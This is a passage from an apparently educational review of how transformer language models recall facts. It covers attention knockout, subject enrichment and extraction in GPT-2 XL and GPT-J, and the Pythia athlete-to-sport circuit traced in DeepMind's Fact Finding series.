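Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking the first token of the prompt, which in many prompts belongs to the subject. Blocking attention to the first token lowers the probability considerably, whatever that token is. When the researchers left attention to it unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. Blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J had lowered the probability by about 20%, but now lowered it by less than 5%. The two peaks remained, in the same order.

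In GPT-2 XL, the researchers also blocked all the subject's positions except one. The probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when the last subject position was among those blocked, but the prediction usually survived when that position was the one left open. These results agree with the causal traces, although the two methods intervene on different things.

Attention knockout can leave indirect routes open, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if "by" never attends to the name, information about Beats Music can reach "owned" in an early layer and travel from there to "by". The drops therefore show that the model depends on the direct route, but not how much information travels indirectly.

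### Measuring what the subject vector contains

To find out what information the last position gets from the subject, Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the vector at the last subject position. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the highest-scoring tokens in layer 25 of GPT-2 XL include "Jr", "era" and "Architects". By layer 35, they include "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". The researchers call this build-up enrichment.

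They turned this observation into a measure, the attributes rate. For each subject, they used a standard search algorithm to retrieve 100 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia, and kept those in which the exact name appeared in the text or in the title of the page or section. On average, 58 paragraphs per subject remained for GPT-2 XL. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters. This left a list of about 1,150 candidate attributes for each subject. The attributes rate of a vector is the share of its 50 highest-scoring tokens that are on the list:

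attributes rate = (number of top-50 tokens on the subject's list) / 50

The list covers about 2% of the vocabulary, so 50 random tokens would have a rate of about 2%. At the last subject position, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it is much higher at this position than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the last token of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject also does the most damage in these layers.

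Some of the associations are already in the embeddings. The highest rate among a subject's tokens averages 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. This seems plausible for names that contain an informative word, such as "iPod Classic". Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in a name gives only 4.1% and 11.5%, so the rest must come from the layers.

In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" can't depend on the relation, because "is owned by" comes later and attention only uses the current and earlier positions. If the model enriches the subject at "Music", it has to do so without any information about which attribute will be needed. The same was true of the preferences in the mood stories.

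### Which layers enrich the subject?

Geva and colleagues next zeroed either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last subject position in ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate in a high layer (layer 40 for GPT-2 XL). Removing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

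The researchers conclude that early MLP layers are the main source of enrichment, but their experiment measures these layers' total effect. The layers might write the attributes themselves, or they might write something that later MLP layers need to add them. Mark Messier's vector still had few recognisable hockey terms in layer 25, which fits the second possibility, although vocabulary projection is less reliable in lower layers. Zeroing ten layers may also disrupt later layers in other ways.

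The vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream give more direct evidence. Geva and colleagues took the 100 vectors that contributed most in each of the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL and projected them onto the vocabulary. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, the top tokens for one vector in layer 4 include "violin", "opera" and "composer". For the company United Launch Alliance, the top tokens for one vector in layer 1 include "aircraft" and "rockets". So at least some early layers add recognisable information about the subject. The researchers found these examples by hand and did not count how common they are.

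*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a different arrangement in a one-layer transformer trained to memorise random facts. The subjects' embeddings held all their attributes, and the MLP layer only selected the requested one. When the researchers gave the embeddings a suitable new set of facts, the same MLP layer could retrieve them without further training. This arrangement probably doesn't explain most of GPT-2 XL's recall, because that model's embeddings have low attributes rates.

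### Extraction events

Enrichment produces a vector that encodes many of the subject's attributes, but only one of them completes the prompt. The last position already holds the relation when the subject's information arrives. Geva and colleagues therefore suspected that the attention heads at that position extract the requested attribute from the enriched vector.

They projected each attention layer's output at the last position onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction event if the top token was the model's final answer. They repeated this for the MLP layers, and for the attention layers while blocking various positions. The table gives the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

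| Outputs examined | Positions blocked | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention | Last subject position | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| Attention | All subject positions | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention | All positions outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention | All except the last subject position and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLP | None | 31.3% | 41% |

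In GPT-2 XL, an attention layer, usually an upper one, produces the answer in about 70% of predictions. This happens in about two layers per prompt on average. Blocking the subject more than halves the share of such predictions in both models.

Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is concentrated at the last subject position and the last position. This is a reasonable summary for GPT-2 XL, where these two positions alone preserve about two thirds of the extraction events. In GPT-J they preserve fewer than half. Some of the loss may again come from blocking the first token, but the other words could also supply information that the last position needs.

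In about 30% of prompts, an extraction event still occurs when the last position can't attend to the subject. The attribute may have reached the last position indirectly, through other positions. The model may also predict from the relation alone, since some heads respond to the relation regardless of the subject.

At each extraction event, the researchers measured the attribute's rank in the subject vector. It ranked about 1,000th there on average, whereas by definition it ranks first in the attention output. The attention heads must therefore promote the requested attribute over many others, rather than copy a token that was already the strongest in the subject vector.

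An average rank of about 1,000 may not be typical, though. The average would be about the same if the attribute ranked 10th in nine cases out of ten and 9,900th in the tenth. If ranks near 1,000 are typical, the requested attribute is usually missing from the 50 tokens that the attributes rate counts. In that case, the rate shows that the vector contains a good deal about the subject, but not that it contains the answer in a form that vocabulary projection can detect.

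### Does extraction depend on enrichment?

If extraction depends on an enriched subject, it should fail when the attention heads receive an earlier version of the subject. Geva and colleagues tested this by giving the heads in all later layers the subject's vectors from the embeddings or from layer 1, 5, 10 or 20. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Early vectors at the relation words had a weaker effect, except for embeddings, which left extraction events in only 5% of prompts. Vectors from layer 1 left them in 59%, close to the normal 68%. The relation words therefore need little processing compared with the subject.

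Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined this step in two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They fixed the subject's vectors at one layer, so that later layers could add nothing to them, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and the model still answered correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 to 20 layers.

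Enrichment for a single fact can thus finish early, even though the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL keeps rising into the upper layers. The two results come from different models and different measures. The attributes rate counts everything related to the subject, whereas Hochman and colleagues tested only whether the model could produce one answer.

The researchers also tested which of the early layers are necessary. They passed the subject's vectors through a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Recalling most facts required several layers, but often not all. The minimal sets of layers skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of cases in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen. For about four in five facts, a second search found another set of layers that also produced the answer, usually deeper in the model. The researchers don't know whether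 the models use these alternative sets in ordinary runs.

This makes it hard to say that a fact is in one layer, or where one step ends and the next begins. In one test, the later layers received the finished subject vector while all earlier layers kept the vectors of the other subject. LLaMA then lost the correct answer on 44.5% of its prompts, and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, the correct answer must have depended on information that other positions took from the subject before its enrichment was complete.

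### Facts in the weights of attention heads

In the account of Meng and colleagues, MLP layers hold the facts and attention heads copy them. Geva and colleagues found evidence that attention heads also hold some facts. If W is the fixed matrix that a head applies to what it copies, and E contains the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then

G = Eᵀ W E

is a table with one row and one column for every token. The entry for "iPod" and "Apple" estimates how much the head would raise the score of "Apple" if it copied from the embedding of "iPod". This uses only the weights, so no prompt is involved.

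For each extraction event, the researchers checked whether the attribute was among the ten highest entries in any subject token's row. At least one head met this condition in 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. If all tokens were equally likely, the 25 heads in a GPT-2 XL layer would produce a match by chance in only about 2% of cases for a four-token name.

These matches came from 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, about an eighth of the total, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads extracted the attribute in at least 10% of prompts. One of them, in layer 43, pairs "Finland" with "Finnish", "Chicago" with "Illinois" and "NSW" with "Sydney". The researchers call such heads knowledge hubs because their strongest pairs cover hundreds of associations.

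Some of these pairs are facts about particular subjects, but others are closer to guesses based on part of a name. A head in layer 44 links "van" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", which gives the right answer for the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch. The head would presumably favour the same answers for anyone with "van" in their name. The method also multiplies the head's matrix by raw embeddings, whereas in a real run the head receives the enriched vector, so it shows that the weights contain an association but not that the head uses it in a given prediction. About 70% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL have no such match, and in those cases the head may depend on what the MLP layers added to the subject.

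### Predictions without an extraction event

In 31.8% of GPT-2 XL's correct predictions, no attention layer has the answer as its top token. MLP layers extract the answer in some of these cases. Geva and colleagues report an extraction event in an MLP layer for 31.3% of prompts, and add that for 10.2% there was none in an attention layer. It isn't clear whether the 10.2% is a share of all prompts or only of those with an MLP event. If it is a share of all prompts, MLP layers alone extract the answer in about 10% of prompts, and no layer of either kind does in about 22%. If it is a share of those with an MLP event, the figures are about 3% and 29%.

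The model still answers these prompts correctly, so the answer must become the top prediction without any single layer ranking it first. Several layers might each give it a moderate score while also raising other tokens. If these other tokens differ from layer to layer, only the answer gains from all of these layers. Later studies found attention heads that work this way. An extraction event requires the answer to outscore about 50,000 other tokens within one layer's output, so a low count of these events doesn't necessarily mean that attention contributes little.

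### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

In the example prompt, the MLP layers add information about the company at "Music", the last subject position. One vector that contributes strongly in layer 20 has "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS" among its top tokens. This vector connects Beats Music to Apple before the model has processed anything about ownership at that position.

Meanwhile, information about the relation moves from "owned" to "by", the last position. Geva and colleagues tracked this with a gradient-based measure, which multiplies each activation by the effect that a small change in it would have on the logit of "Apple". This estimates how much each position contributes to the answer in each layer. "Owned" contributes noticeably only in the first few layers, after which the last position appears to have taken in its information.

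The subject's contribution lasts until much deeper in the model. Eventually the contribution of "by" grows and the others fade, until "by" accounts for nearly all of the total in the last layer. This is the extraction step, in which attention heads at "by" use the relation to select "Apple" from what the model has gathered at "Music". The gradient doesn't show which heads do this. The researchers report a head in layer 37 whose weights link "iPod" to "Apple", but they report it for another subject, iPod Classic, and name no head for Beats Music.

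### How this differs from the first account

The two studies agree that the model prepares the information at the last subject position and that attention in later layers carries it to the end of the prompt. *Factual Association*, a set of teaching notes by Kowshik and Feucht (2024), treats the 88% drop as confirming Meng and colleagues' findings, but Geva and colleagues themselves stress the differences between the studies.

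Meng and colleagues attributed recall to the middle MLP layers and Geva and colleagues emphasised the early ones, but the two findings may be compatible. In the causal traces, a clean vector in the lowest layers had an effect only if later MLP layers could process it. In the knockouts, removing early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate many layers later. Both results would be expected if, during enrichment, later MLP layers build on what earlier ones wrote, and each study would then have measured a different part of that process.

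The role of attention changed more. In the first account, attention heads deliver what the MLP layers have retrieved, while in the second they select one attribute from many, and their weights contain some of the associations. This selection also explains how the model can use the same vector at "Music" to answer questions about the company's owner, industry or products.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, call a version of this three-step account the "canonical picture" of factual recall. They note that later work has refined it by finding several mechanisms whose contributions are additive. The emphasis on MLP layers may not hold for every model family. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject position in models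 based on Qwen.

### What vocabulary projection and the word list miss

The attributes rate and the extraction events both rely on vocabulary projection's assumption of shared coordinates. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that this assumption often holds for the residual stream but may be less accurate for the separate outputs of attention and MLP layers. Extraction events depend on those separate outputs, so if an attention layer outputs "Apple" in a form that a later MLP layer has to convert, the method records no extraction by attention.

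Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is only approximate, especially in early layers, so the attributes rate could rise partly because vectors become easier to read as they approach the output. They doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate is low in the embeddings and still rises in the last few layers, where the projection is most accurate. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which reuses the measure, notes that the original calculation rescaled the vector in the final layer, so the last point of the curve should be read with some care.

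*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that in 2023 Belrose and colleagues found the projection unreliable for some models and developed the tuned lens, which learns a correction to the vectors before projecting them. Repeating the measurements with such a correction would help show how much of the rise is enrichment and how much is a change of coordinates.

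The Wikipedia list has a different weakness. It contains words that appear near the subject's name, whether or not they describe the subject. Mark Messier's top tokens in layer 35 include "Rangers" and "Oilers", two teams he played for, but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", for which he never played. A paragraph about his career could easily mention all four teams, and they would then all count as attributes. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" alongside "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high rate may therefore mean only that the vector contains the right topic or region, not the facts that distinguish the subject from similar ones.

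Even a correct word doesn't show how it is related to the subject. "Apple" could be on the list for Beats Music because Apple bought the company, because the two once competed, or because an article compares their products. The attributes rate is the same in all three cases. It also doesn't isolate a direction for any particular attribute, which requires comparing many subjects whose value for that attribute is known.

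## An athlete's sport traced from name to answer

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, traces how Pythia-2.8b completes "Fact: George Brett plays the sport of" with "baseball". This is the same model that stores people's preferences at commas in the mood stories. To find directions for a single attribute, the series compares 1,500 athletes who each play one of three sports.

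The researchers found the heads that carry the sport to the answer and derived a direction for each sport from the weights of one head. They failed at their main goal of explaining how the MLP layers map a name to a sport.

### Why so narrow a task?

The team wanted to study superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. Facts seemed a good place to look for it because there are always more to learn, so a model makes better predictions if it packs them tightly. The researchers guess that GPT-3 stores more facts than it has neurons (4.7 million).

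Names of people are especially suitable because each token alone carries little information about the person. Adam Smith shares one token with Adam Driver and the other with Will Smith, so the model has to combine the two before it can retrieve any facts about him. Athletes also provide hundreds of examples for each possible answer. The researchers preferred to understand one narrow case thoroughly and only conjecture that other facts work similarly.

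The researchers took several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football) a probability above 50%, so accuracy starts at 100%. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, because a model picking a sport at random for athletes it didn't know would be right about a third of the time. The 50% threshold makes this less likely.

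Every prompt opens with the same example, that Tiger Woods plays golf. The example makes clear that the answer should be a sport, without favouring any of the three sports being tested.

The circuit has three stages, which match the three-step account of factual recall fairly well. Layers count from zero, and the model has 32.

| Layers | Components | Position | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Mainly attention heads | Last name token | Bring the tokens of the name together |
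| 2 to 6 | MLP layers | Last name token | Turn the name into a vector from which the sport can be read |
| 16 and later | Attention heads | Last token of the prompt | Carry the sport to the answer |

### The heads that carry the sport

As in the sentiment studies, the Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the answer. They paired a prompt about Tim Duncan, who plays basketball, with one about someone who plays a different sport, such as George Brett. They then patched activations from the second prompt into the first to measure each component's direct effect, at the last position, on the logit difference between the two sports.

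Only a few components had much effect, among them six attention heads. auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, a reconstruction of the circuit in code, lists these heads as 16.20, 17.30, 19.24, 21.9, 22.15 and 22.17. They attend mostly to the last name token. Otherwise they tend to attend to the start of the text or a line break, as heads often do when they have nothing to copy. Some heads matter only for certain sports. Head 19.24, for instance, is consistently important only for baseball players.

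These heads directly raise the logit of the correct sport, so the vector at the last name token must already contain the sport when they read it. The researchers then used path patching to find which earlier components wrote the information these heads copy. The second to sixth most important heads depended heavily on the output of the most important one, 16.20, at the last name token.

Head 16.20 therefore contributes in two places. At "of", it copies the sport from the name to the answer. At the last name token, it mostly attends to that same token and writes the sport there again, and the later heads copy what it wrote. Its input comes largely from MLP layers at the last name token.

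### One direction per sport, from the weights

When a head attends to a single position, its output is a fixed matrix times the vector there. This matrix is the product of two others. The value matrix W_V compresses the vector into a short value vector, and the output matrix W_O expands the result to the length of the residual stream. The unembedding then gives each sport a score. If u_s is the unembedding row for sport s, x the vector at the last name token and x̄ the average of x over athletes, then

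score(s) = u_s · W_O W_V (x − x̄) = d_s · (x − x̄), where d_s = (W_O W_V)ᵀ u_s

Dividing d_s by its length gives a direction for sport s. The formula treats the model's rescaling of vectors as fixed. It involves no training, because W_V, W_O and u_s are all weights of the model. The athletes affect the result only through the average x̄, which sets the zero point.

A toy model with invented figures has a residual stream with two entries, and its matrix W_O W_V has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). George Brett's vector is x = (3, 1) and the average is x̄ = (2, 2), so x − x̄ = (1, −1).

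| Sport | Unembedding row u_s | d_s | Score for Brett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Basketball | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Football | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | −2 |

Running the head first gives the same scores. The head turns (1, −1) into (2, 0), and the unembedding rows turn that into scores of 2, 0 and −2, so the answer is baseball.

In Pythia-2.8b, the Google DeepMind team replaced everything the model does with the last name token from layer 16 onwards with these three scores. The highest score corresponded to the correct sport for 98% of the athletes. Some of the remaining errors occur because the model has already identified the athlete before the last token of the name, and head 16.20 then attends to the earlier token. The causal traces of "Windows Media Player" showed something similar.

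The researchers had also trained a logistic regression classifier on the same vectors, which was quicker and worked well from layer 6. They consider the directions from the weights harder to overfit and more principled, because it is clear how the model uses them.

For sentiment, five ways of fitting a direction gave somewhat different results, and only interventions could show which direction later layers respond to. Here the direction is, by construction, the one that head 16.20 reads. It could still predict the answer poorly if the other heads read something else, but they mostly copy from 16.20. The method depends on finding the right head first, and the researchers warn that trying every head in the model and keeping the most accurate one would bring back some risk of overfitting.

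### From the name to the sport

To find the layer where the sport first appears, the researchers applied these directions to the final token of each name in earlier layers, adjusting only the average. By layer 6, the highest-scoring sport was correct for about 90% of the athletes, and accuracy had largely levelled off by about layer 8.

This seems to conflict with the path patching, in which MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 contributed most to head 16.20's input. The researchers think these later layers amplify a representation of the sport that earlier layers have already computed. If so, a component can make a large contribution without adding new information, and a search for large contributions will find the amplifiers more easily than the layers that look up the sport.

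Unlike Geva and colleagues' prompts, the athlete prompts include a line about Tiger Woods that hints at the relation before the name appears, so the model might recall George Brett's sport only because of that line. To test this, the researchers gave the model only a start-of-text marker and the name. Accuracy fell only a little, so the model recalls the sport whenever it processes the name.

They also replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, which again did little damage. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. Attention must therefore combine the tokens of the name in the first two layers, after which the MLP layers can work on the final token of the name alone.

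| What remains of the model before the scores | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy later |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | About 90% | 98% at layer 16 |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 | 85% | 94% after layer 15 |
| The same, also without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% after layer 15 |

The boundary at layer 6 is partly a matter of convenience. Accuracy rises fairly steadily with more layers, though the gains are smaller after about layer 5. The researchers say they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15.

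### Adding two halves of a name

For two-token names, the first stage is close to addition. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer both take as input the vector that enters the layer, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the token's embedding and acts as a second embedding table. Heads in layers 0 and 1 then copy a transformed version of the first name to the last name.

The researchers fixed the attention weights in these layers at their averages and also removed the layer 1 MLP. What enters layer 2 at "Brett" is then

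x = first("George") + last("Brett") + constant

where "first" and "last" are tables with one vector for every token. Fixing the attention weights cost little accuracy beyond the cost of removing the MLP. Because the tables differ, the model can tell "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname.

The sum identifies the athlete but mostly doesn't reveal the sport. A classifier trained on it predicted the sport correctly about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. It probably did better than guessing because some athletes have distinctive names. The remaining accuracy comes from the MLP layers.

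In the last post in the series, Nanda and colleagues tested whether early layers in general process nearby words. They compared the vectors for tokens in ordinary text with those for the same tokens after removing all but the few words before each one. The two were more similar in early layers than in later ones, but even in layer 0 their cosine similarity was often below 0.95. It was particularly low at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". This is consistent with preferences being stored at commas, although the researchers mention other possible explanations.

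### How complete is the circuit?

These tests keep only part of the model and read the sport with the scores. A stricter test runs the whole model with everything outside the circuit disabled and checks the model's own answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) did this in two ways, replacing the outside activations either with averages over many prompts or with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit got none of the answers right with the second athlete's activations and did far better with the averages.

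The likely reason is that the replacement activations support the second athlete's sport, whereas averages support no sport in particular. The circuit still supports the correct sport, but the replacement activations outweigh it, so the rest of the model must also carry a good deal of information about the sport. The paper points out that this doesn't refute *Fact Finding*, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to list every component involved. The exact circuit is also partly a matter of interpretation, since the posts leave the set of connections ambiguous, according to auto_circuit. The auto_circuit version uses names of three tokens.

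Researchers at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in a different model with 18 layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) presents the work as preliminary, comparable to results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For every feature active at "Jordan" in layer 9, they multiplied its activation by the effect that a small change along its direction would have on the logit difference between "basketball" and "golf":

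attribution = activation × (feature direction · gradient of the logit difference)

One feature scored clearly higher than the rest. In other texts, it is active on words such as "layup" and "point guard". The same calculation gave a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams.

Other features respond to the ends of full names. One, active on "Judas Priest", mattered for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams, which suggested that the model recognises Williams by her first name alone. The researchers changed the surnames of a few athletes to Smith, and the model kept its prediction in exactly the cases where the full-name feature had not mattered. This small but direct test shows that the model doesn't always need to combine the tokens of a name.

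Many heads in that model turn the basketball feature into basketball words, and the same heads do the same for baseball. Pythia's reliance on head 16.20 may therefore be unusual. *Summing Up the Facts*, which groups heads by what they attend to, also found many heads that extract attributes from the subject.

### Linear maps for other relations

The last stage for sports is linear because the important heads nearly always attend to the same place and the unembedding reads their output directly. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether models decode other relations linearly too. They treated everything between the subject's vector s and the answer as one function F, without separating heads from MLP layers, and approximated it by

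F(s) ≈ β J s + b

Here J is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and β is a scaling constant. The map is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

To estimate J, the researchers took several subjects for one relation, such as musicians and their instruments, and computed the Jacobian for each. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how much each entry of F(s) changes when one entry of s changes slightly. J is the average of these matrices, and b is the average over the same subjects of F(s) minus that subject's Jacobian times s. The researchers then tested whether the resulting map gives the model's own answer for new subjects.

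According to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), the estimate assumes only that F is differentiable. Suppose s is a single number and the two examples are s = 1 and s = 3. If F(s) = 2s + 1, the slope is 2 at both, b is 1, and the map is correct everywhere. If F(s) = s², the slopes are 2 and 6, averaging 4, and b is −5. This map gives 3 instead of 4 at s = 2, and 15 instead of 25 at s = 5. One can compute such a map for any differentiable F, so only its accuracy on new subjects is evidence that the relation is close to linear.

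Hernandez and colleagues call a map faithful when it reproduces the model's predictions. For almost half of the relations, the maps matched those predictions more than 60% of the time, and they consistently beat random guessing. Simpler versions that passed s on unchanged or only added a constant vector did poorly, so both the matrix and the constant are necessary.

The map failed for some relations that the model completes correctly, such as a company's chief executive. The researchers conclude that the model decodes these relations in a more complicated, non-linear way. There are few possible sports, but a chief executive could be almost anyone, and a single matrix may not be able to separate so many names. A single matrix would also fail to describe the step if the heads attend to different places for different companies, or if a later MLP layer has to process what they copy.

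The map also doesn't identify which components implement it, because J combines every route from the subject's vector to the answer, including routes through later MLP layers. For sports, the product of two matrices in one head accounts for nearly all of the model's accuracy, a more specific result about a much narrower relation.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how well linear maps could read out facts about more kinds of subject in three language models. For each relation, they trained a map on 80% of the subjects and used it to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer for the rest. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In the best layer, it averaged 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. A second set of facts, drawn from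 Wikipedia, gave a similar pattern.

On that second set, readability peaked about three quarters of the way through each model, much later than layer 6 of 32. Choosing among three sports is far easier than picking one token from a whole vocabulary, so a weak signal may be enough for the first task but not the second. The models also differ. The early layers in *Fact Finding* may therefore show when a coarse attribute becomes readable, and more specific facts may become readable only in later layers.

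### How do the MLP layers look up a sport?

By this point, the Google DeepMind team had reduced recall for two-token names to a sum of two vectors, five MLP layers and three scores. This reduced model gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The team then tried to explain what the five layers compute.

They can't simply add up evidence from the two halves of the name. If they did, the outputs f would satisfy

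f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Since Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, the swapped names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would on average score as high for basketball as the real ones. To avoid this, the model needs something like a logical AND that is true only when "Michael" and "Jordan" appear together. One neuron can compute this by adding 1 for each matching token, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so the team expected the model to share neurons between athletes.

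In their first hypothesis, each neuron reads the raw tokens of a name and adds everything the model knows about that person in one step. Each neuron responds to many full names, and each name activates many neurons. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan by mistake, but these errors would differ between neurons, so only the correct facts would add up. The researchers tested three predictions of this hypothesis, which they call single-step detokenization.

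The hypothesis predicts that the five layers work side by side, without using one another's output. The researchers tested this by cutting the connections between pairs of MLP layers, replacing what one passed to the other with an average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This result alone doesn't disprove the hypothesis, because layer 2 might make the same simple change to every name, and later layers might rely on that change.

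The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The model answered correctly for nine facts about Michael Jordan, and for each the researchers measured how much removing each neuron at "Jordan" affected the correct answer. The effects for different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympics, perhaps just because both answers are years. This result directly contradicts the hypothesis, though it comes from a single athlete.

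The third prediction is that the neurons that feed head 16.20 compute the AND themselves. To test it, the researchers measured a neuron's average activation on four groups of names and computed

non-linear excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other first names with Jordan) − (Michael with other surnames) + (names with neither)

An AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and a plain sum gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The researchers compared this value before and after a neuron's nonlinear function to tell whether the neuron computed the AND or received it from an earlier layer. In the median case, neurons that computed the AND themselves and passed it directly to head 16.20 supplied only about 23% of the total, so most of the total involves an intermediate step. The researchers warn that the test required many subjective choices, though the result was robust to them.

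### Scrambling a name before looking it up

Their second hypothesis has such an intermediate step. The first few MLP layers would turn each name into a vector almost perpendicular to every other name's vector, even when the names share a token. Later layers could then respond to "Michael Jordan" without also responding to "Michael Duncan". The researchers call this hash and lookup, after hash functions, which turn similar inputs into unrelated outputs.

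The strict version of the hypothesis, in which the layers before the lookup only scramble the name, is wrong. If it were right, a trained classifier could not read the athlete's sport until the lookup began. Instead, the classifier's accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, although it increased noticeably between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling should also produce MLP outputs of similar length for known and unknown names, but the outputs were longer for known names, even in layer 1.

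A looser version remains possible, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport. The researchers measured how far each MLP layer breaks the equation above, from 0%, where it holds exactly, to 100%, where "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" are no closer to the two real names than random names are. Most layers reached 60% to 70%, compared with 20% to 40% after the researchers shuffled the layers' weights, so training has made the layers break the equation more. This is evidence that the layers do some scrambling, but not that scrambling is their main function.

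Neuron 6045 in layer 5 also appears to take part in the lookup. It is more active on a baseball player than on another athlete in 89% of random pairs, where chance would give 50%. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to a drop in the geometric mean probability of "baseball" from about 85% to 75%.

The neuron partly amplifies an existing baseball signal, since its input weights overlap with the baseball direction. When the researchers removed this overlap, the neuron still separated the players in 83% of pairs, so it also responds to something else about them. It isn't specific to baseball, and in Wikipedia text it is also active on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping".

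### What the researchers concluded

After six to seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up on explaining the lookup. They could not assign it to particular neurons or even to a single layer, and they suspect it may have no simpler description. A network that learns a general rule needs intermediate results that researchers can search for. But nothing about the name "George Brett" implies baseball, so the model has to memorise the pair. Nanda and colleagues therefore expect to find only the name and an increasingly accurate version of the sport, which fits the smooth rise in accuracy.

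Simpler networks were no easier to explain. The researchers trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers. They had complete control over the data but still found no meaningful intermediate steps. They left these experiments out of the posts because all the results were negative.

The lookup may still have a structure that the researchers failed to find. The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and they studied only 1,500 facts, one for each athlete. Neurons that look disorganised on this sample might follow a pattern across everything the model knows about people. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only a few of many possible hypotheses.

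They advise treating the early MLP layers as a table that assigns a vector to each known name, much as the embedding assigns one to each token. Researchers can then study which directions the vector contains and how later layers use them, without knowing how the model computed the vector. In a later review, Nanda still counted the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, but he called the results fairly negative and said he had seen little work build on them.

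### Has anyone explained the lookup since?

Recent work has built or trained networks that store known facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLP layers that hold chosen facts instead of analyzing a trained model, but they describe the mechanism of fact storage in language models as unclear. Their construction shows one way an MLP layer could store facts, but training may have produced a different one in Pythia.

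Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that stores attributes in the subjects' embeddings, but this doesn't explain the lookup in Pythia either. Storing attributes that way requires a separate embedding for each subject, and many people share the names "Michael" and "Jordan". Pythia therefore has to distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan after the embeddings, and the evidence still suggests that the MLP layers do this.

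Hochman and colleagues found that LLaMA and Qwen can often recall a fact through more than one set of layers, which may help explain why the search in Pythia failed. If several layers can each supply part of the same fact, removing one neuron or cutting one connection will show only a fraction of what it contributes. No published work has yet explained, neuron by neuron, how a trained language model gets from "George Brett" to "baseball".

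## Attention heads that each add part of the answer

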